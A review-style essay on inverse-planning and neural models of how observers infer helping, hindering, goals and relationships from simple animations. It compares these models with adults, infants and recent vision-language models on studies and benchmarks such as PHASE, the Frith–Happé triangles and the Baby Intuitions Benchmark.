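Ullman and colleagues tested a fuller version of this calculation on 20 adults. Their animations showed a large and a small agent in a maze with a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. The small agent wanted to reach the flower or the tree, but about 40% of its moves failed. The large agent's moves never failed, and it could push both the boulder and the small agent. Its goal might be to reach the flower or the tree itself, or to help or hinder the small agent.

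The experiment used 24 scenarios, and each video stopped at four points, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, people chose one of four goals for the large agent (flower, tree, help or hinder) and rated their confidence. Many scenarios were ambiguous at first. In one, the large agent wandered over both objects, so its goal could have been either one. Then it stepped down into the small agent's path and blocked it, and the people's answers and the model's both changed to hindering.

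In the model, each move carried a penalty of 1 and staying put a penalty of 0.1, and β was 2. The large agent predicted the small agent's actions by working out its plan, while the small agent assumed that others moved more or less at random. The model was not given either agent's goal, so it had to infer both goals together.

The rival model used ten visual cues and did no planning. The cues included how far the large agent had just moved, how close it was to the small agent and how far each of them was from the two objects. The researchers fitted their weights to people's answers. Baker (2008), in *Theory-Based Social Goal Inference*, had already given a reason to doubt such cues. Someone trapped in a corner may have to run toward a pursuer to get away, so moving closer doesn't always mean wanting to be close.

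| Judgment | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Help versus hinder | 0.73 | 0.44 |

*Correlation of each model's predictions with people's judgments*

The cue model predicted judgments about the flower and the tree slightly better than inverse planning did, and it predicted equally well whether people saw a social goal at all (both models scored 0.84). But it often gave help and hindrance about equal probability in clips where people were sure which they saw. Distance and movement could indicate that the large agent was involved with the small one, but not whether it was helping or hindering.

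By the end of the full videos, inverse planning favored the same goal as people in 23 of the 24 scenarios. The cue model also did poorly in new settings. When the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, the correlation was 0.36.

These results are good evidence that people use more than the ten cues on the list, though a model using different cues might have done better. The list included the small agent's distance from each object but not whether that distance had just grown or shrunk, which seems obviously relevant to judging help. Torabian and colleagues cite later work in which a model based on visual relations between shapes matched people's judgments better than one with explicit social and physical knowledge. The inverse planning model also had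 some advantage because the researchers chose its range of possible rewards to suit their animations.

The model's judgments differed most clearly from people's when the favor was small. In one scenario, the small agent is at the entrance to the room with the flower. The large agent comes up from below, nudges it one step closer and then leaves for the tree. People took the nudge as strong evidence of helping, perhaps because they give credit for a gesture even when it makes little difference. In the model, the nudge was not strong evidence, because the small agent was about to get there anyway and the large one could have saved itself the effort.

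The model also can't explain help with a hopeless task. Its helper acts only if the recipient has some chance of a worthwhile reward, but people often help others toward goals they think are out of reach. Ullman and colleagues suggest making the helper also value bringing the recipient into a better position.

### How relationships change the reading of an act

People usually know something about the relationship between those involved when they interpret an act. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) added relationships to the calculation and tested it in six experiments with 1,554 participants. Their stories concern intimacy rather than helping. In a typical story, two people at a food truck either share a burrito by taking turns biting it, find a knife to cut it, or walk away.

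The model treats the two people as a single actor that weighs its desire for the food against effort and discomfort:

utility = desire × how well the act satisfies it − effort − discomfort

discomfort = interpersonal risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Each part also has a weight that the researchers estimated from the data, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. Biting from the same burrito carries a high risk, which causes little discomfort for a couple but a lot for two people in a formal relationship.

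So one act can have several explanations, and learning about one changes how likely the others seem. When participants knew the relationship was formal, they took sharing as a sign that the pair really wanted the food. When they didn't know the relationship, they took biting from the same burrito as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the pair was very hungry or a knife was hard to get. The same pattern appeared in stories about sharing a sleeping bag or letting someone use an unlocked phone.

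The model's predictions correlated with people's changes of mind at about 0.99, close to the noise ceiling. These correlations used averages over the 16 scenarios in each experiment, which can hide any errors on particular stories. Some of the comparisons were also weak tests of the model. For example, a version without the discomfort term had no way to infer intimacy. The comparison with a version that contained only discomfort is more informative. That version correctly predicted that risky sharing would suggest intimacy, but not that hunger or a missing knife would weaken that impression.

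Intimacy is different from the social weight α. Chen and colleagues point out that coworkers can care a great deal about each other's success while their relationship stays formal. Still, knowing about a relationship could affect judgments of help in a similar way, by changing the prior. Suppose the observer on the hill knows that the actor and the climber are friends, and starts with a probability of 0.8 for help and 0.1 each for hindrance and indifference. The climber might want to reach the top or the bottom. One push up raises the probability of help to 0.84 and makes the observer 85% sure that the climber wants to go up. If the two are rivals and the priors for help and hindrance are swapped, the same push raises the probability of hindrance to 0.84 and suggests that the climber wants to go down.

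### Objections

The best-known objection is that nobody could do all this arithmetic in the time it takes to see that someone is helping. The hill example needs only 18 utilities, one for each combination of three acts, three values of α and two possible goals for the climber. But the number grows quickly in richer settings. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) calculate that the computation needed for exact inference rises in proportion to the number of possible goals. In their task, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and nine to eleven blocks can spell 150 to 800 English words.

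Part of this burden comes from assuming that actors plan perfectly, because the observer would need the best plan for every goal in advance. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) avoids this by modeling actors that plan in stages with limited effort, so the observer has to follow only partial plans. An observer can also consider fewer options. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a language model usually generated two to four alternatives to what the pair had done, and the calculation compared only those. These methods reduce the computation needed, but they don't show that people's brains carry out the calculation.

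Another objection is that somebody has to supply the list of possible goals. In the maze experiment, Ullman and colleagues gave the model four goals for the large agent, and people had to choose from the same four. Supplying the list skips the step of thinking of the right explanation, which is much of the difficulty of understanding a stranger.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people think of a few likely goals from what they have just seen, then use inverse planning to discard the ones that don't fit. For example, someone who sees the letters "ink" stacked up may think of "pink". If the agent then puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because an agent spelling that word would have no reason to cover a letter it needed.

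The researchers asked 100 people to type their guesses as the blocks moved. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with people's guesses, the combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36. Full inverse planning over every possible word scored 0.31, and guessing without planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. The advantage is small, but the version closest to people tracked only two guesses at a time, so it needed much less computation than checking hundreds of words.

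A language model can also write the list, as in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), where it turned the written description of a scene into a set of possible goals, available actions and rules. A vision-language model then extracted the positions of objects from the images, and an inverse planning program did the inference. The combined system used a fairly small vision-language model, but it matched people's judgments better than much larger models, such as OpenAI's o3, that answered the questions directly.

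In one of its tests, an assistant worked with another player to get a gem, but according to the instructions the two were a team, so the system didn't have to work out whether the assistant was helping. Both studies also limited the possible goals, using a dictionary in the word task and instructions in the mazes. Someone watching two strangers in a kitchen isn't given a list of possible goals.

The last objection is that people often act irrationally. The formula with β allows only for random mistakes. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the same rule and acknowledges this limit. Random mistakes also make each act less informative. If β is 1 instead of 2, one push up on the hill gives help a probability of only 0.62.

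*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to other mistakes that follow a pattern. An actor may confuse their goal with a similar one, plan badly because they don't think far enough ahead, or do something they didn't intend. An observer using such a model can recognize what someone was trying to do even though the attempt went wrong.

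The actor may also be wrong about what the recipient wants. Suppose the climber wants to go down, but the actor thinks it wants to reach the top and pushes it up to help. An observer who knows the climber's goal and assumes that the actor knows it too would put the probability of hindrance at 0.76. Ullman and colleagues similarly assumed that their agents knew exactly how the maze worked, which they describe as a simplification. To recognize failed help, the observer must track what the actor believes as well as what the recipient wants. It also needs some idea of how common such misunderstandings are, or it could excuse any act of hindrance as an honest mistake.

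## Can models read help and hindrance in animations of simple shapes?

Whether one agent can help another often depends on physical details, such as how heavy a box is or whether an agent fits through a gap. The mazes that Ullman and colleagues used had few such details, but *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) included them in 500 short animations in the style of Heider and Simmel. Researchers have since used these animations to compare several kinds of model with people. In the latest comparison, a program that simulates the agents came fairly close to human judgments, while a neural network and a vision-language model did not. However, the program had some large advantages.

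### The PHASE animations

Each clip lasts 10 to 25 seconds and shows a red agent and a green agent on a flat surface with walls, a colored landmark in each corner and up to two round objects. The agents differ in size and strength. Each sees only a cone-shaped area in front of it, so it may have to search for an object before moving it. In one clip, a weak green agent struggles with a pink object until the red agent helps. In another, the green agent is moving an object when the red agent takes it away.

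The researchers did not animate these scenes by hand. They gave each agent a goal and a social weight α of +1, 0 or −1, then let a planning program choose the agent's moves and a physics engine work out what happened. The planner tries to maximize this reward:

reward = (1 − |α|) × own reward + α × other agent's reward − cost

When α is +1 or −1, the first term is zero, so an agent in PHASE that helps or hinders has no other goal. The agents also know each other's goals. Both assumptions make the scenes simpler than real life, where people have other goals while they help and sometimes misjudge what the recipient wants.

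Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, used 100 of the clips to compare people with models. For each agent, the observer chooses one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue object to the red landmark or keeping the green agent away from the yellow one. The observer also says whether the agents' relation is friendly, neutral or adversarial. The researchers sorted the clips into four types:

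| Scene | What the agents want | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | The same outcome | Friendly |
| Independent | Different outcomes that don't conflict | Neutral |
| Competing | Conflicting outcomes for the same object | Adversarial |
| Opposing | One wants to stop the other from reaching its goal | Adversarial |

These relations are broader than help and hindrance. Two shoppers who reach for the last loaf of bread get in each other's way, but neither is trying to make the other fail. By the definitions used here, only the opposing scenes contain hindering. "Friendly" also covers both an agent that helps another and two agents that happen to share a goal.

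In an earlier study, *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) collected ratings of the relation in all 500 clips from 308 people, with at least ten ratings per clip. They then compared the most common rating for each clip with the social goals that the simulator had given the agents.

| Social goal in the simulator | Rated friendly | Rated neutral | Rated adversarial |
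|---|---|---|---|
| Helping (129 clips) | 114 | 12 | 3 |
| None (296 clips) | 80 | 96 | 120 |
| Hindering (75 clips) | 4 | 4 | 67 |

People mistook help for an adversarial relation, or hindrance for a friendly one, in only 7 of 204 clips. But when neither agent cared about the other, people still saw a friendly or adversarial relation about two thirds of the time. For example, two agents that both want the blue ball at the green landmark look like a team. People seem to have judged the relation by whether the agents' goals were compatible, and the labels in the 2026 comparison follow the same principle.

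### How SIMPLE works

The program that did best in the comparison is called SIMPLE, for "simulation, planning and local estimation". It is a form of inverse planning, but it checks each explanation by simulating the whole scene:

1. Propose. SIMPLE starts with 15 hypotheses, each of which specifies both agents' goals, social weights and strengths. It favors goals that an agent reached or moved toward. It picks the social weights at random, on the assumption that at most one agent is trying to help or hinder. A small neural network estimates the agents' strengths from their speeds and accelerations.
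2. Simulate. For each hypothesis, a planner and a physics engine work out how two such agents would have moved from the same starting positions.
3. Compare. SIMPLE adds up the distances between the simulated and observed positions over the whole clip. The weight of a hypothesis is proportional to exp(−0.05 × total distance), so one that is off by 20 units more than another gets 37% as much weight.
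4. Revise. For each hypothesis, SIMPLE picks a stretch of ten time steps, usually one where the simulation went badly wrong, and proposes a new hypothesis based on that stretch alone. It then accepts or rejects the replacement by a rule that favors better matches. It repeats this process six times.
5. Add up. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that include it. The relation counts as friendly if either agent has a positive social weight, or if neither has a social goal and both want the same thing.

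The revision step is useful because some parts of a clip are more informative than others. Once one agent is blocking another, it can be hard to tell where the blocked agent was going, but its path before contact may show this clearly.

### SocialGNN and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Malik and Isik designed a neural network called SocialGNN to classify relations without simulating anything. It represents each frame as a graph, in which the points are agents and objects and a line joins any two that are touching. Each point includes the position, velocity, angle and size of its agent or object. The network combines the information at the two ends of each line, and a memory unit carries the result from one frame to the next. After the last frame, a classifier labels the relation friendly, neutral or adversarial.

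Malik and Isik built a similar network that received the same information as one long list instead of a graph, and it predicted people's ratings less well. Adding a list of which things were touching did not improve its predictions.

The original SocialGNN predicted only relations, so Ying and colleagues extended it to predict goals as well. They added the landmarks as points, joined them to anything nearby and trained the network on labeled PHASE clips. (They give the number of training clips as 500, but that is the size of the whole collection, and their own split leaves 320 for training.)

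Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, had no such training. It received each video with a written prompt, in which the researchers explained the shapes, landmarks and walls, defined the three relations and listed all 36 goals. The model had to name ten possible goals for each agent and give a probability for each of those goals and each relation.

The researchers mentioned in the prompt that bigger things are heavier, but not that the agents differ in strength or see only part of the scene. The human participants had a tutorial and a quiz about how the agents behave, which may have given them a better idea of why an agent would, for example, wander away from the object it wanted.

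Ying and colleagues also tested a version of inverse planning without physics. It represented facts such as "the red agent is touching the blue object" but not force or weight.

### How people and models did

Two hundred people took part, with 20 judging each clip. On average, a person got 89% of the relations and 78% of the goals right, compared with 33% and about 3% for guessing. SIMPLE was the most accurate model on both tasks. Its accuracy differed significantly from people's only on goals in competing scenes.

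The researchers also checked whether the models were unsure about the same clips as people. They compared each model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each answer. The agreement between two random halves of the participants gives a rough noise ceiling.

| Correlation with people's answers | Relations | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the participants | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| SIMPLE | 0.78 | 0.82 |
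| SocialGNN, Gemini 2.5 Pro and planning without physics | Below 0.6 | Below 0.6 |

SIMPLE fits human judgments much better than the other models do, but it still falls clearly short of how well one half of the human participants agrees with the other, especially on relations.

The other models did much worse on goals than on relations. The model that planned without physics, for example, was good at recognizing neutral relations between agents in independent scenes, but it got only 35% of their goals right. A correct relation is weak evidence that a model has understood the scene. If one agent heads for a red circle and the other for a blue one, a model can call the relation neutral without knowing what either agent plans to do with its circle.

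### When a tug-of-war looks like teamwork

SocialGNN got none of the relations right in scenes where the agents competed, and often labeled the agents as collaborating. Judging from the published scores, there were only about 11 of these clips. Even so, a model guessing among three labels would miss all 11 only about 1% of the time, so the error looks systematic.

Many competing scenes turn into a tug-of-war, in which both agents hold the same object and pull it toward different landmarks. In SocialGNN's graph, each agent has a line to the object, as it would if they were carrying it together. The agents also move together because both hold the object. Malik and Isik found that the original network did worse without the lines between agents and objects, even when it kept the lines between the two agents. So the network seems to depend on agent-object lines, which usually help but are the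 same in a tug-of-war as in teamwork.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also did poorly in competing scenes. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could be partly due to a weak grasp of physics, which other research has found in vision-language models. They did not test that explanation separately, and the model may have failed earlier, for instance by losing track of which agent was holding the object.

SIMPLE handled the tug-of-war better because two agents with the same destination would not move in such a jerky, conflicting way in a simulation. It got 91% of the relations right in competing scenes. But it got 59% of the goals right, compared with 76% for people, and it often labeled these scenes as opposing or independent.

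In one clip, red is taking the blue circle to the yellow landmark when green steals the circle because it wants it somewhere else. SIMPLE identified red's goal but gave much of its probability to green trying to keep the circle away from the yellow landmark, which would make green a hinderer rather than a rival. The relation score doesn't capture this mistake because it counts both cases as adversarial. The mistake is important for studying hindering, since the two cases differ only in the actor's intention.

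### Was the comparison fair?

SIMPLE and SocialGNN received the exact position of every agent and object, while Gemini had to work out the positions from the video, so its errors could come from poor vision, poor social inference or both. Giving Gemini the positions as text would have helped to distinguish these causes, although a language model might find long lists of coordinates hard to use.

SIMPLE also had an unusual advantage, because it ran the same kind of planner and physics engine that had produced the clips. When it tried the correct hypothesis, its simulation was likely to closely match the clip. Someone watching real people has no such access to how they make decisions. The result shows that simulation can work with an accurate simulator, but not how well it would work with an approximate one.

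Netanyahu and colleagues had three people steer the agents through 100 scenes that matched the PHASE test clips. Viewers' most common answer was right for 96.5% of the goals and 92% of the relations, and they rated the movement about as humanlike as in the computer-generated clips (4.06 against 3.98 on a five-point scale). SIMPLE would have much stronger evidence behind it if it did nearly as well on these clips as on the computer-generated ones.

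Ying and colleagues argue that SIMPLE, unlike neural networks, needs no training. That is mostly true, but SIMPLE uses a small network trained on PHASE clips to estimate the agents' strengths.

The human scores of 89% and 78% are for the average individual. In a separate experiment with other participants, Netanyahu and colleagues took the most common answer for each test clip, and it was right for 99% of the relations and 97% of the goals. SIMPLE scored 88% and 87% in the same paper. So SIMPLE does about as well as one person but not as well as a group, whose members' mistakes partly cancel out. SIMPLE also has room to improve, because the group's scores show that the clips contain enough information to get almost every answer right.

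### Do people simulate too?

Ying and colleagues conclude that people probably recognize social events by simulating them in a similar way. Earlier results with SocialGNN make this less certain. When Malik and Isik trained the network on people's ratings instead of the simulator's labels, it predicted the ratings better than SIMPLE did on ordinary PHASE clips. SIMPLE did better only on a set of 100 clips with new layouts and goals. The 2026 comparison also used mostly new layouts, so it tested SocialGNN where the network was already known to be weaker.

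This suggests that SocialGNN's main problem is generalizing from a few hundred examples. That is a serious weakness in a model that has to handle unfamiliar scenes, but it doesn't rule out that people sometimes rely on visible patterns. SIMPLE also required thousands of times as much computing power, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the model probably doesn't reflect how people recognize social events so quickly.

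Brain recordings suggest that people may do both. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned 25 people watching ten-second PHASE clips. SocialGNN and SIMPLE both matched activity in an area that responds to visible interactions and in an area involved in thinking about other people's minds, and each model explained something that the other did not. The researchers had expected SocialGNN to match the first area and SIMPLE the second.

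SocialGNN's match with brain activity rose and then fell during the clips, while SIMPLE's grew steadily. People might form a quick impression from movement and contact, then work out the agents' goals as they see more. However, the researchers had not planned this timing analysis, and the difference between the models was statistically clear in only one of the two brain areas.

### Newer models and the Frith–Happé triangles

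Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine newer models on a different set of animations. It appears to be the most recent study of its kind, although companies have released stronger models since.

Each Frith–Happé animation shows two triangles for about 20 seconds. In some clips, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other. In others, one chases or follows the other, and in the rest, both drift at random. There are four clips of each type. None is specifically about helping or hindering, but a viewer who can't see that one triangle is coaxing another would probably also miss many kinds of help.

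Each model described what happened in its own words, without being given any hint that the triangles might have intentions. Three other language models then scored each description for intentionality and appropriateness. Intentionality (0 to 5) is how far the description presents the triangles as acting on purpose or responding to each other's thoughts and feelings. Appropriateness (0 to 3) is how well it fits the story the clip was meant to show. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used scores that human raters had given to two groups of adults in a 2002 study by Castelli and colleagues, one without autism and one with what that study called high-functioning autism.

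| Clips of coaxing, mocking or deceiving | Intentionality (0–5) | Appropriateness (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic adults | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Autistic adults | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.08 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.92 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.17 | 1.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
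| Grok 4.3 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Average of the nine models | 2.31 | 0.94 |

All nine models scored below the non-autistic adults on both measures. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that when the two scores are combined, every model is closer to the autistic group, though they warn against treating this as a diagnosis. On the separate measures, the models on average described less intention than the autistic adults did, but what they described fitted the story better. For chasing and random movement, the models' average was closer to that of the non-autistic adults, so the models fell furthest short on stories that depended on what one triangle wanted the other to think or do.

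The models, however, saw each clip as a single still image rather than a video. The researchers took 16 frames from the clip, arranged them in a four-by-four grid, and numbered them to show the order. The frames were more than a second apart, even sparser than the ones Yun and Lu gave GPT-4o.

With the numbers, five models gave the highest intentionality scores to the coaxing, mocking and deceiving clips, lower scores to chasing and the lowest to random movement, but without them, none did. At least some of the difficulty was therefore in working out what happened when.

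Zhang and colleagues then reversed the order of the frames for four of the models, and the scores for the clips of coaxing, mocking and deceiving hardly changed. Average intentionality went from 2.65 to 2.56 and appropriateness from 1.08 to 1.06. Heider and Simmel's viewers, by contrast, told very different stories when the film ran backward. With only a single frame from the middle of the clip, the models still scored 1.96 for intentionality. They seem to have based their descriptions more on how the scene looked than on the order of events. Order is essential for recognizing help, because the same frames can show a climber going up a hill or coming down it.

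These checks involved only four clips of the relevant type and one attempt per clip, so the exact figures could easily change. The models might also use order better if they saw the movement. The researchers chose the grid partly for its low cost, after testing nine formats with Gemini 2.5 Pro on three clips. By their measure, scores from the grid were 86% similar to those from full video. That is reassuring for one older model, but a newer model with better video processing might lose much more when a clip becomes a still image.

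There is also some doubt about the scores because no human rated the nine models' descriptions, although the three judging models gave the expected scores to 14 example descriptions from the original research. And a low score for intentionality doesn't prove that a model missed the intention. A model asked only what happens in an animation may report that one triangle circles the other because it interprets the question as a request for a literal description. Then asking what each triangle was trying to do would help show whether the model missed the intention or just left it out.

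## Do models form the expectations about agents that infants form?

When a model describes an animation badly, it may have misunderstood the scene or just described it too literally. The violation-of-expectation method avoids this problem because the observer doesn't have to describe anything. Researchers measure an infant's surprise by how long it looks at an event, and a model's by its error in predicting the next moment of a video. Such a model "expects" an event only in the sense that its error is lower when the event happens.

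Most studies of this kind test expectations about what a single agent wants. Inferring a goal is only one part of recognizing help, but an observer who is wrong about the recipient's goal can easily mistake help for hindrance.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several infant experiments into tests for models. One comes from Woodward, who repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching left for a ball instead of a bear, then switched the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, so they seem to have expected it to reach for the same toy rather than the same place.

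In the benchmark, simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. The test has four stages:

1. Training. The model learns from about 28,000 episodes in which agents always behave as expected. These introduce parts of the tests separately. For example, an agent crosses the grid to reach a single object, or keeps choosing the same one of two objects right beside it.
2. Familiarization. Eight clips show how one agent behaves, such as always crossing the grid to the same one of two objects.
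3. Test. The objects switch places. In the expected ending, the agent goes to the same object as before. In the unexpected ending, it goes to the old place, where the other object now is.
4. Scoring. Researchers find the frame with the largest error in each ending. The model gets the pair right if that error is larger for the unexpected ending, so guessing gives 50%.

The unexpected ending looks more like the earlier clips, so a model can't succeed just by predicting the same movement again.

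Other tasks test whether a model expects different agents to have different preferences, or expects an agent to go to its second choice when walls surround its favorite. Another tests whether the model expects an agent to take a short path, unless that agent has already moved inefficiently. The last tests whether the model expects an agent to fetch a key only when a barrier blocks its way.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three neural networks, two that predicted the agent's next move and one that predicted the next frame. All three were good at predicting short paths, but they scored 26%, 48% and 48% on the preference task. The two that scored 48% tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The one that scored 26% did much worse than guessing because it had learned to predict that the agent would go to the old location. Either tendency could lead a model to misjudge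 help. For example, a model that predicts the recipient will go to the nearest object may classify a push toward that object as help, even if the recipient has been trying to reach something else.

### How infants did on the same tasks

The benchmark's correct answers came from earlier infant studies, which used different scenes. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) later tested the benchmark's own animations on 58 infants aged 11 months, with 47 to 49 completing each task. The infants showed the predicted surprise on only two of the six tasks. They expected agents to keep pursuing the same object and an efficient agent to keep taking efficient paths.

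The other four results do not show that infants lack these expectations. Infants may not have understood what the key did, because it was an unfamiliar tool. In the task with two agents, the new agent appeared only in the "expected" ending, and infants may have looked at it because it was new.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise was from the infants'. The distances ranged from 0.30 to 0.49. A hypothetical model that registered no surprise at all scored 0.14, closer to the infants than any of the real networks.

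This comparison is too harsh on the models. Looking times vary a lot from infant to infant, so the average difference between endings is small, and even a model with strong, correct expectations would differ somewhat from the infants. On efficient paths, for example, the networks and infants agreed on which ending was more surprising, but the networks showed a larger difference between the endings. Comparing which ending was more surprising is more informative than comparing the size of the difference. Infants expected agents to pursue objects, while the networks expected them to return to a location or had no clear expectation.

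### Later models

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, came closer to matching infants' expectations with a video transformer they first presented in 2022. This type of network learns which parts of a video are relevant to one another. To save computation, the model used only the three small patches of each frame that had changed most since the previous frame. It scored 82% on the preference task.

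*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses inverse planning instead. Its program uses the eight familiarization clips to estimate which object the agent prefers and how efficiently the agent acts (the β of the hill example). An ending counts as surprising if it changes these estimates a lot or if the agent's movements were very improbable.

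| Task | Three networks from 2021 | Video transformer | Inverse planning | Infants surprised as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object after a switch | 26–48% | 82% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Preferences differ between agents | 48–50% | 49% | 99% | No |
| Favorite object out of reach | 74–82% | 90% | 99.7% | No |
| Efficient agent stays efficient | 95–99.5% | 98% | 96% | Yes |
| Inefficient agent may stay inefficient | 50–74% | 30% | 97% | No |
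| Key only when needed | 67–80% | 93% | 98.5% | No |

The inverse planning program nearly solved the benchmark, but it received the exact positions of everything and the rules of the grid. It also had a built-in assumption that agents have preferences and pursue goals. Its success shows that these assumptions are enough for the tasks, but it doesn't show that a model can learn them from video.

The video transformer did learn from video, but it relied on quirks of the training clips. In those clips, the key was always next to the agent, and the barrier had always vanished by the time the agent reached its goal. In the tests, the model usually predicted that the key would vanish at the first step, even when the agent was far from it. It also often predicted that the barrier would vanish near the end, although nobody had used the key. Its 93% score on the key task is therefore poor evidence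 that it learned what keys are for.

The video transformer's lowest score, 30%, is harder to judge. The benchmark marks a model correct if a wasteful path surprises it less when the agent has been wasteful before. The video transformer was usually more surprised in that case. But the infants did not clearly make the benchmark's distinction either, and Stojnić and colleagues think that infants expect efficiency by default. A model's score can therefore fall as its expectations become more like those of infants.

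Small differences in these scores mean little because the scores depend on how researchers calculate surprise. Gandhi and colleagues measured it by the largest error in any frame because averaging over frames gave lower scores. Hein and Diepold used the average because it raised their scores on most tasks. Using the largest error instead lowers the video transformer's score on the key task from 93% to 85%.

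*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) combined a transformer with a network that represents the scene as a graph. The combined model scored higher than any earlier model on three of the five main tasks and, unlike the earlier networks, could connect preferences to particular agents.

*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) also tested general-purpose vision-language models on a version of Woodward's test. The models saw 100 videos of a person or animal going to one of two objects, and 100 of an inanimate thing, such as a ball, being knocked toward one by a swinging pendulum. The objects then switched places, and the model chose which of two pictures came next. A person or animal should go to the same object as before, while an inanimate thing should end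 up in the same place, regardless of which object is there.

| Correct choices | Person or animal | Inanimate thing |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% |
| Four other models | 35–53% | 47–60% |

Qwen 3.5 Plus did at least as well as adults on videos of both animate and inanimate things, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not reliably different from adults on either. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the old location for both. It would have looked like the best model in the group if Treger and Ullman had shown only inanimate things. Companies have since released stronger models, so the failures may be out of date. The successes are also not quite comparable with infants' surprise, because the models answered a question about two pictures.

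Treger and Ullman also trained their own networks on the task, starting from existing image and language models. A network that first learned to tell animate from inanimate things, by whether they moved on their own, then learned to predict their behavior almost perfectly. One that learned everything at once reached only 85%, even with much more data. Training a model to recognize goals before help might have a similar benefit, but simple scenes of icons alone are not enough evidence for that.

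### A benchmark with helpers and hinderers

*An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to agents that interact. The benchmark has eight test tasks, with 1,000 episodes each, and twelve training tasks that introduce the elements of the tests.

In both the helping and the hindering task, a pentagon goes to an object while two other agents are present. A barrier then appears. One of the other agents moves it out of the pentagon's path in the helping task, or into the path in the hindering task, while the other, the bystander, does nothing. In the final scene, only the three agents remain. The pentagon should approach the helper rather than the bystander in the helping task, and the bystander rather than the hinderer in the hindering task.

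Li and colleagues tested a transformer that predicts the next frame:

| Task | Expected ending | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | The recipient approaches the helper | 60.7% |
| Hindering | The recipient approaches the bystander | 58.3% |
| True belief | An agent that saw an object move looks in the new place | 97.5% |
| False belief | An agent that missed the move looks in the old place | 2.4% |
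| Agent's goal | A shape that moves by itself goes to the same object | 40.8% |
| Object's path | A shape that a spinner knocks goes to the same place | 53.5% |
| Social imitation | An agent copies the one it had approached | 38.6% |
| Practical movement | The same movement could just be a way to reach an object | 50.2% |

With 1,000 pairs per task, the helping and hindering scores are reliably above chance, but the model still got about four in ten pairs wrong. Some of these errors may not be about help. In one hindering clip, the model correctly predicted that the pentagon would approach the bystander, but from the wrong direction. Because the score depends on the difference between predicted and actual pixels, the model can score poorly for getting the path wrong even when it predicts the destination correctly.

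The task also requires more than recognition, because a model could recognize the helper and still not expect the recipient to approach it. A model could also succeed by using the rule that agents approach whoever removes a barrier and avoid whoever adds one. This rule doesn't take into account what the recipient wanted, and it would fail if a barrier protected the recipient from a pursuer.

Li and colleagues report no infant data on these animations, so it is also unknown how infants would do. As background for the two tasks, they cite studies in which infants preferred helpers, but 37 laboratories could not reproduce that preference in the hill experiment. Even if infants reliably preferred helpers, that would not show that they expect the recipient to share the preference.

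The two belief scores add up to almost exactly 100% because the model nearly always predicted that the agent would go where the object really was. A model that doesn't account for agents' beliefs would have trouble recognizing mistaken help, such as when an actor brings someone a box, wrongly thinking it still contains that person's lunch.

### What prediction error can miss

A model's error covers the whole picture, so a model can get a test right for the wrong reason. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) examined this with pairs of possible and impossible physical events, comparing the error over the whole picture with the error at the place and time of the violation. For one partly trained model, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the model was right over the whole picture but wrong at the violation, so its success came from elsewhere in the picture.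 This model was right slightly less than half the time on either measure, and the two measures agreed more often by the end of training.

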